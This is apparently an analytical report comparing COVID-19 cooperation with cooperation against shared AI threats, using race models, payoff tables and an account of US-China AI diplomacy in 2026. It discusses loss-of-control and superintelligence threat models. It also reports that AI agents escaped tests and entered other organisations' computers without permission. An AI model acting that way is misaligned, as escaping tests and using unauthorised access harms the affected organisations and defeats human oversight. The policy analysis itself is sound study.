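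The larger number of countries with export bans is less informative than it looks, because governments reacted to one another. If one large exporter's ban frightened twenty importers into imposing their own, the twenty-one bans are closer to one independent observation than twenty-one.

The 2009 pandemic took place under different politics and killed far fewer people than COVID-19, an estimated 284,000 in its first year. This probably strengthens the scarcity explanation, because a milder disease should have made sharing easier, yet rich governments still put their own people first. The 2009 pandemic is much weaker evidence of how far a friendlier president could have limited the damage in 2020, when fear was greater and the United States and China were already at odds.

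Predictions are better evidence than explanations made afterwards, and Fidler made one in May 2010. He wrote that a more severe influenza would reinforce the pattern of 2009, because rich states would value their freedom of action more, and that hope for a breakthrough in a crisis was misguided. COVID-19 was not influenza, but rich states again bought first and shared later. He was too pessimistic about institutions, since the influenza framework followed a year after his article, and in 2020 governments set up COVAX within months, although they then outbid it for vaccines.

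## Is an AI threat the same kind of cooperation problem as a pandemic?

Fidler could predict much of what rich states did in 2020 because the 2009 pandemic had posed much the same problem. COVID-19 can help predict how states will respond to AI only if AI also poses a similar problem. The closest counterpart to a pandemic is a shared AI threat, meaning harm that no government wants. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. An arms race is a better comparison for one state using AI to attack another, because the attacker wants the harm.

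Much of the research concerns artificial superintelligence, a system that would greatly outperform people at almost all economically useful work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) note that nobody is certain it can be built.

### Seven points of comparison

| | COVID-19 | Shared AI threat |
|---|---|---|
| Do states want the activity behind the danger? | No, though they valued travel and trade | Yes, for wealth and military power |
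| How many must agree? | Nearly all, since an outbreak can start anywhere | At first, the few that can build the most advanced systems |
| Who holds the means? | Mainly governments, with vaccine makers | Mainly firms |
| Can a state shield itself? | Partly, with borders and vaccines | Probably not from loss of control of a very capable system |
| Can others verify restraint? | Partly, because patients and travellers reveal an outbreak | With difficulty, because a developer can keep a system private |
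| How much warning is there? | Years in general, weeks for this virus | Unknown |
| Do experts agree on the risk? | Mostly, by March 2020 | No |

The biggest difference is that states want AI. The blog post *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* calls COVID-19 "essentially pure threat", whereas AI also brings benefits. In the quarantine game, a country had no reason to cheat once the other had acted. But a country that pauses AI development alongside its rival may still be tempted to restart, because it could gain a great deal by developing AI alone.

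An AI agreement would need fewer parties than a pandemic agreement. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, because so few have the necessary computing power and skilled people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the range of a human mind. Most of these programmes probably could not compete with the leaders. Two governments can bargain more easily than 196, though each is more likely to compare its gains with the other's.

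Those governments would first have to control their own firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. They point out that firms would slow down more readily if they counted the losses to society. A government ought to count those losses, but it also worries about military advantage.

Self-interest gives states a stronger reason to cooperate on AI than it did on vaccines. Rich countries could protect themselves against new variants with boosters, so "no one is safe until everyone is safe" was only partly true of COVID-19. Roussel and colleagues argue that losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the developer and its rival alike. That shared danger encourages cooperation only if governments believe in it, and experts disagree about AI much more than they did about the virus.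 In data they cite on more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Nobody knows how much warning there would be of an AI threat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It assumes that half of that progress and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months. The scenario is not a forecast, but it shows how a long warning period could still leave very little time when the danger is greatest.

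### What kind of good is AI safety?

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply Barrett's types to AI and find all three.

- Safety research can be a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to prove that a system will behave as intended, everyone can use it.
- Safe development is a weakest-link good, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone.
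- Safety standards need the combined effort of many countries, since developers can move to places with laxer rules.

Like a vaccine, an AI safety discovery protects people only once it is used, and using it may slow a developer down. Making the discovery (the best-shot part of the problem) is therefore probably easier than getting every developer to use it (the weakest-link part), just as discovering a COVID-19 vaccine was easier than sharing it.

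Safe AI development seems to fit Sandler's "weaker-link" category better than the strict weakest-link one, because the least careful developer can add the most risk but the others' risks also count. Suppose three developers each run a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total chance is about 3 per cent. If one cuts corners and runs a 20 per cent chance, the total rises to about 22 per cent, and the other two can do little about it. But if all three run a 10 per cent chance, the total is about 27 per cent and each one's caution matters equally.

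The least careful AI developer, unlike a country that neglects polio vaccination, may gain by winning the race. AI safety is therefore not automatically a coordination game, even though it has a weakest-link structure.

The weakest link in AI safety is also unlikely to be a poor country, at least at first. Rich countries have to help poor ones detect outbreaks in a pandemic, but rich states and their firms create most of the danger from AI. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good could spread responsibility so widely that these developers escape it. Poorer countries worry that safety rules will keep them from sharing in AI's benefits.

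### Race models

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* explains that an AI race can be safe, but becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed diverges from everyone's interest in safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of how that happens.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

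A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore plays roughly the same role as k in Grieco's formula for relative gains.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

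s = μ/(en)

and that is the safety level every team chooses, unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case they choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, safety is 0.5. With five teams it falls to 0.2. Each team is then less likely to win, so it worries less about the danger it would cause by winning recklessly.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

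| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity raise the danger. So does information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. The model leaves out a good deal, since the teams choose only once and cannot respond to one another.

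Later models differ about who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer that ignores safety suffers the setback, which fits a failed product better than a loss of control. In recent models, everyone shares the danger. Gan's model has three laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on more capable systems. If they race, the scenario takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule on research would lengthen the scenario to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 54 per cent.

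In Gan's model, laboratories go too fast because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds and wants to arrive before the others. If one slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would choose the assumed racing speed, and took the 75 per cent figure from another group's scenario. The model offers a possible explanation for such a race, but it is not evidence that real laboratories face those odds.

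Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome they find. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, holding back is stable and racing is not.

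### An illustration with two states

A simpler game with invented numbers shows why the size of the risk matters so much. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race for a prize worth 100 or to pause. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, worth 50 on average. If only one races, it wins the prize. If both pause, each gets 30. A disaster subtracts 300 from each state's payoff, and its probability is p if both race and p/2 if only one does. For simplicity, the winner keeps the prize even if disaster follows.

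| | B races | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A: 50 − 300p; B: 50 − 300p | A: 100 − 150p; B: −150p |
| A pauses | A: −150p; B: 100 − 150p | A: 30; B: 30 |

If B races, A does better by racing too when 50 − 300p > −150p, which means p < 1/3. If B pauses, A does better by racing when 100 − 150p > 30, which means p < 7/15. Both states prefer a joint race to a joint pause only when 50 − 300p > 30, which means p < 1/15.

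| Probability of disaster if both race | A's best choice if B races | A's best choice if B pauses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/15 (about 7%) | Race | Race | Both race, and both prefer this to a joint pause |
| 1/15 to 1/3 (7% to 33%) | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma: both race, though both would gain from a joint pause |
| 1/3 to 7/15 (33% to 47%) | Pause | Race | Each wants the other to pause |
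| Above 7/15 (47%) | Pause | Pause | Both pause without needing an agreement |

At a probability of 20 per cent, for example, each state loses 10 if both race but gains 30 if both pause. Game theorists call the situation in the third row "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

The outcome of the game depends on the risk that governments perceive, whatever the true risk is. If A thinks that p is 5 per cent and B thinks it is 50 per cent, A races and B pauses, so the less worried state determines how much danger both face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same point about the least cautious developer. Governments may also give the risk too little weight because, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while a misaligned AI is a prospective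 one. Rich states weighed vaccine sharing in much the same way, comparing a definite loss now with a modelled benefit later.

The size of the loss from a disaster matters as much as its probability. If each state lost 3,000 in a disaster instead of 300, every threshold would be a tenth as high, and both states would pause once they thought p was above about 5 per cent.

The result also depends on how dangerous a lone racer is. Suppose one state racing is as dangerous as two, so that the probability of disaster is p in either case. If B races, A does better by racing too, since pausing would not make it safer. If B pauses, A prefers to pause once p is above 7/30, or about 23 per cent. Above that level, the states face an assurance game like the one over quarantines. If p is 30 per cent, A should pause only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that B will, but at 50 per cent it needs to be only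 38 per cent sure. A greater fear of disaster therefore lowers the trust needed to pause, but states without that trust will still race.

Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a model in which the two states may also differ in capability. They fix the risk from racing at 15 per cent and vary the harm from losing control, relative to the value of winning safely. If the harm is small, the states race, and if it is very large, both pause. In between, the result can be a trust game, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the last case, since participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

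Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear the technology. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which may not reflect what governments believe. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

### Checking on a rival, and sharing with one

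In most of these games, a state needs to know what its rival is doing. People outside a country can detect a large outbreak there, as ProMED did with Wuhan, because people fall ill and travel. A secret AI project may show no outward sign until its developer uses the result. The developer can hide the work inside a large data centre more easily than the building itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a government could sign a safety agreement and continue in secret, through classified programmes or private companies.

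In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide a new capability for a fixed time before they deploy it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it becomes to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop if their rivals stop, but poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition, a contest over who will give up first.

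This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information raises the danger. But the teams in their model choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only frightens them. Firms that can respond over time can use the same information to check that a rival has stopped, and can threaten to restart if it hasn't. So verification is likely to help most when it shows what each side is doing, and could do harm if it mainly shows who is ahead.

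The two sides would also have to agree on what they were verifying. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several meanings of slowing down, including halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Inspectors could count computer chips fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to judge whether such confidence was justified.

Rivals can share some safety work without helping each other compete. Blomquist and colleagues think this is true of tools for detecting harmful content, testing procedures, plans for responding to accidents, and ways to shut systems down. Research on making a system pursue the intended goals, or on making it more reliable, is harder to share because it may also make the system more useful. They place interpretability, the study of how a system reaches its outputs, in both categories. The division resembles the one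 between outbreak data and vaccine technology.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a joint project for safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER. It would need access to leading developers' systems, which rivals would be least willing to give. Gan's model suggests going further and having every laboratory publish its findings on capability immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger it added, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan accepts that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals could read it too. A laboratory that kept its findings secret would also have a reason to race again.

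### From COVID-19 to AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, as she used the term, AI transforms the economy gradually, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This would give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most institutions had wasted them.

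- Governments had learned from SARS, but those lessons did not transfer well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms.
- Most Western countries wasted at least a month of warning.
- People were still comparing the disease to flu in March 2020, and those who called for early action seemed to be overreacting.

She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one. She later added that governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they could improve with practice.

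Some readers objected that the pandemic resembles a sudden takeoff more than a slow one, since the virus appeared within weeks, while advanced AI might already be doing much of the world's work before it became dangerous. Krakovna's point about preparation still holds, because experts had warned of such an outbreak for years. Readers also objected that most governments acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a danger that built up over several years. However, AI may never produce a moment like March 2020, when full hospitals forced governments to decide.

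Perhaps the best objection to the comparison is that developers can choose not to build a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can stop new viruses from appearing. AI cooperation should then be compared with what governments did to prevent a pandemic before 2020. That record is also discouraging, since governments had left vaccine production concentrated in a few countries. Cooperation on AI may be even harder than the pandemic suggests, because preparing for a pandemic offered few immediate rewards, while holding back on AI means giving up large ones.

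*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* is more optimistic. It argues from the whole pandemic that crises usually end in a middling outcome, neither triumph nor extinction. It also predicts that people will have to live with advanced AI once someone builds it, as they had to live with the virus. A critic replied that humanity might die even in the middling outcome, and that nobody knows whether it would. The optimistic view also depends on governments getting more than one chance. COVID-19 came in waves, so governments that handled the first one badly could do better in the next. Roussel and colleagues stress that loss of control over AI could be irreversible, in which case governments could not learn from a first failure and try again.

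## Which explanations predict the same failure over an AI threat?

In 2026 several American companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and in some cases entered other organisations' computers without permission. The reactions to these small failures, and the AI diplomacy of 2025 and 2026, give a first indication of which explanations for weak cooperation against COVID-19 also apply to AI. The evidence is still thin because no government has yet had to choose between stopping a valuable AI system and risking a disaster.

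The table ranks the five explanations by how well they seem to carry over, starting with the best.

| Explanation | Prediction for a shared AI threat | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivalry | The United States and China exchange warnings but withhold anything that could put the other ahead | Each can check on the other, or fears a disaster more than defeat |
| 2. Weak institutions | No rule obliges anyone to report a danger or stop a dangerous project | Binding duties that cover companies and exist before a crisis |
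| 3. No leader | Nobody organises a joint response unless the United States does | Washington restrains its own firms and offers others terms |
| 4. Nationalist-populist governments | They dismiss expert warnings and reject international rules | New leaders, or populist voters who want AI rules |
| 5. Blame-shifting | After a disaster, leaders accuse a rival, which then stops sharing information | Leaders criticise concealment and leave honest reporting alone |

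### Rivalry over AI

Grieco expected states to care more about relative gains when a gain converts easily into power, and AI meets that condition much better than outbreak data did. A system that writes good software can also look for weaknesses in another country's networks. In September 2026, President Trump described the AI competition in terms of relative gains. He said "You're going to have a winner and a loser" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

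Under Grieco's formula, rivals can still accept some deals. Suppose the United States is considering three deals with China, with invented gains for each side. The last column shows how sensitive the United States must be to the gap in gains (k) before it refuses each deal.

| Deal | US gain | China's gain | US refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of AI accidents | 4 | 5 | 4 |
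| Exchange methods for testing models | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Sell China the best AI chips | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |

If k is 1, the United States accepts the first two deals and refuses the third. This is close to what happened in the autumn of 2026.

In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed. On 25 September the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind, and the Chinese text refers to AI. In 2020 a quarrel over the virus's name helped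 prevent a G7 statement, but this time each side used its own term and went ahead.

The Commerce Department then tightened American chip controls, announcing a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

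The rule could matter a good deal. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. China can still buy Nvidia's older, less advanced H200 under licence. Selling it earns money and preserves the American lead, as a government concerned with relative gains would want. China has ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to its efforts to build its own chips.

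Domestic politics also affected the rule, which came after Republican losses in the midterm elections strengthened calls for a harder line on China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. Using a single value of k for the whole government therefore simplifies a good deal, as it did in 2020.

China's response was restrained. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports, but still supported the dialogue.

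### What the November talks produced

In the September agreement, the two governments promised another exchange by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and their governments set the next formal dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published before that date. No account of the dialogue's results seems to have appeared by the end of the month, so only the outcome of the leaders' meeting can be assessed.

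Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned security risks and human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is broader but vaguer. For instance, it is unclear whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

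Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

These promises fit the rivalry explanation, because neither side gives the other much that it could use. They are also hard to enforce. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If speed wins battles, an army that keeps its promise may lose to one that secretly breaks it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

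The rivalry explanation would be hard to defend if the United States sold China its best chips, or if the two countries shared safety research that also made their AI systems more capable. Neither had happened by late November.

### Institutions with less power than the WHO

The international bodies that deal with AI have even less authority than the WHO had in 2020.

| Body | Members | What it can do | What it cannot do |
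|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, under the IHR | Nearly all states | Demand reports of outbreaks, use unofficial ones, declare an emergency | Inspect or punish |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Publish yearly assessments of research on civilian AI | Demand data from governments or companies |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Bring governments together to discuss AI each year | Make binding rules |
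| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Run joint tests and compare methods | Order a company to hand over a model |
| US–China incident channel | Two states | Pass on warnings | Require either state to send one, as far as they have said |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. When it appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. American officials called the panel an overreach. The network of institutes, made up of government bodies that test AI models, began work in November 2024. The British and American institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

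The incident channel is the nearest equivalent to the IHR's duty to report an outbreak. The IHR specify which events states must report and how soon, but *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A government also has to know about an accident before it can warn anyone. Governments largely oversee the hospitals where laboratories find outbreaks, but private companies run the most advanced AI systems. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, so federal officials could easily hear about them late.

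The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American AI system attacks a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the attack. If Washington sends a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, Beijing can lower its estimate to about 5 per cent if it gets a warning, and should raise it to about 66 per cent if it doesn't. But if Washington also sends warnings after 80 per cent of its deliberate attacks, to make them look like accidents, Beijing's estimate stays at 30 per cent whether or not it gets a warning. A channel therefore works only if each side has some way to check the other's claims, such as access to the system's records.

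The EU has gone further than any international body in making AI developers report incidents. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and it provides for fines if they don't. The WHO cannot fine a government that fails to report an outbreak. But the Act covers only companies that offer their models in the EU, and few leading developers are European.

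The design explanation has the same weakness here as it did for COVID-19, because the states with the most advanced AI are among those that prefer weak rules. But AI rules are also weak partly because they are new. Governments had been holding conferences on infectious disease since 1851, while the UN's AI panel was about a year old when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Governments can still agree on what counts as an incident before they know which side will have the first serious one, which would be easier than agreeing afterwards. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?", 2026) proposes that the dialogue also cover what developers must do before they release a system.

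### A leader that will not bind its own firms

During the COVID-19 pandemic, other countries needed American money, vaccines and experts. For AI, they mainly need the United States to restrain its own companies, which build many of the most capable systems. A president can do this without asking Congress for a foreign aid budget, but may have to give up some of the country's lead in AI.

In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. The next month about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused.

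The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, went some way in the other direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
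2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it includes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. As in the quarantine problem, a company that suspects its rivals of choosing lenient auditors has a reason to do the same.

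The accord also commits no foreign company or government. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai in July 2025. But Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, and it cannot restrain American firms in any case.

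On this evidence, the leadership explanation correctly predicts the lack of worldwide rules, but not the incident channel that Washington set up with Beijing while rejecting global regulation. It ranks below the rivalry explanation because it cannot explain why a state able to lead is unwilling to.

### Populists on both sides

Trump's policy fits Pevehouse's expectation that populists prefer bilateral deals to international bodies. In November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then described the planned guardrails as something he and Xi would do, "the two of us". That preference does less damage with AI than in a pandemic if two states build most of the dangerous systems.

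Trump's treatment of expert warnings is harder to classify. He has called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that require care. After returning from Shenzhen, he said it might be "too super". His change of tone followed weeks of warnings from industry as well as politicians, so he may take a technology executive's fears more seriously than an epidemiologist's.

Government type has not predicted AI policy well elsewhere. Italy, under the right-wing populist Giorgia Meloni, passed the EU's first comprehensive national AI law in September 2025. Britain's centre-left Labour government was the other prominent non-signatory at Paris, partly because it thought the text did not cover national security enough.

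American populists also disagree among themselves about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from regulating it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley both opposed the measure. During COVID-19 right-wing populists resented an elite that included doctors and health officials, but with AI that elite includes the billionaires who own the companies, so the same resentment can lead to demands for stricter rules. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed unlimited building of data centres, mostly because of noise and pollution. Rules on those problems would do little to prevent a loss of control of AI.

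A change of government could affect US policy on AI as much as it affected US membership in the WHO. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If a future administration agreed, it would still have to deal with China's reaction, which was not an issue in rejoining the WHO.

### Nobody to blame yet

Blame is the weakest explanation for the reaction to the 2026 incidents. The agents belonged to American companies, so leaders had little basis for blaming a foreign culprit. The White House did not turn against the companies either, and invited executives to sign the accord, which asks firms to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Ansari wanted Congress to rein in the laboratories, but her party did not control the White House.

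There were smaller signs of blame. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was arguing for competing harder, and did not connect Chinese models with the American companies' incidents. Trump also replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, though the outages may have had nothing to do with AI.

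The incidents harmed few voters directly, so leaders had little public anger to deflect and the theory remains untested. An incident that cut off electricity to millions of people would put far more pressure on a president, and many Americans would be quick to suspect China even if the cause was a runaway AI system that nobody had ordered to attack.

Blame ranks last among these explanations because it would arise only after a disaster. It would then do most harm to the incident channel. A government that warned its rival about an accident would give that rival evidence to use in public, so officials might keep quiet. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep alerts confidential for a time, although China's experience with the WHO shows how easily confidentiality becomes concealment.

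### Could cooperation do better this time?

Only a few states lead in AI, which is a good reason for hope. If safety depends on every state keeping a promise, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 98 per cent for two states, 90 per cent for ten and 14 per cent for 196. Snidal's argument that a small group can replace a hegemon therefore fits AI better than it fit the WHO's budget.

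But the group must include two rivals, and it may grow as computing becomes cheaper and developers publish models that anyone can download. An agreement between two states might therefore work for only a few years unless they used that time to bring in others.

Companies have also asked for restraint. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity might lose control of AI and urged researchers to leave their "default path". The White House accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law.

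These requests make sense for a company that would slow down if its rivals had to as well. They may also be partly self-serving, since large companies can afford audits that would burden smaller competitors, and asking for a law carries little risk when the president opposes one. The companies could show they are sincere by letting auditors publish what they find, including findings that delay a profitable release.

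Nuclear rivals have made agreements under worse conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. That year they also banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. They agreed most easily on what they could check from outside each other's territory. For AI, this suggests limits on chips and large data centres.

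The comparison has limits. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas companies own most advanced AI. The two powers had also just come close to war, and the AI incidents of 2026 frightened far fewer people. Nuclear agreements can also lapse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and when Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that November, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

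The closest precedent for the AI incident channel is a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement specified which events required a warning. The AI channel also depends on relations that could worsen quickly, because its dialogue takes place within trade talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives 10 January 2027 as the end date of the current trade truce.
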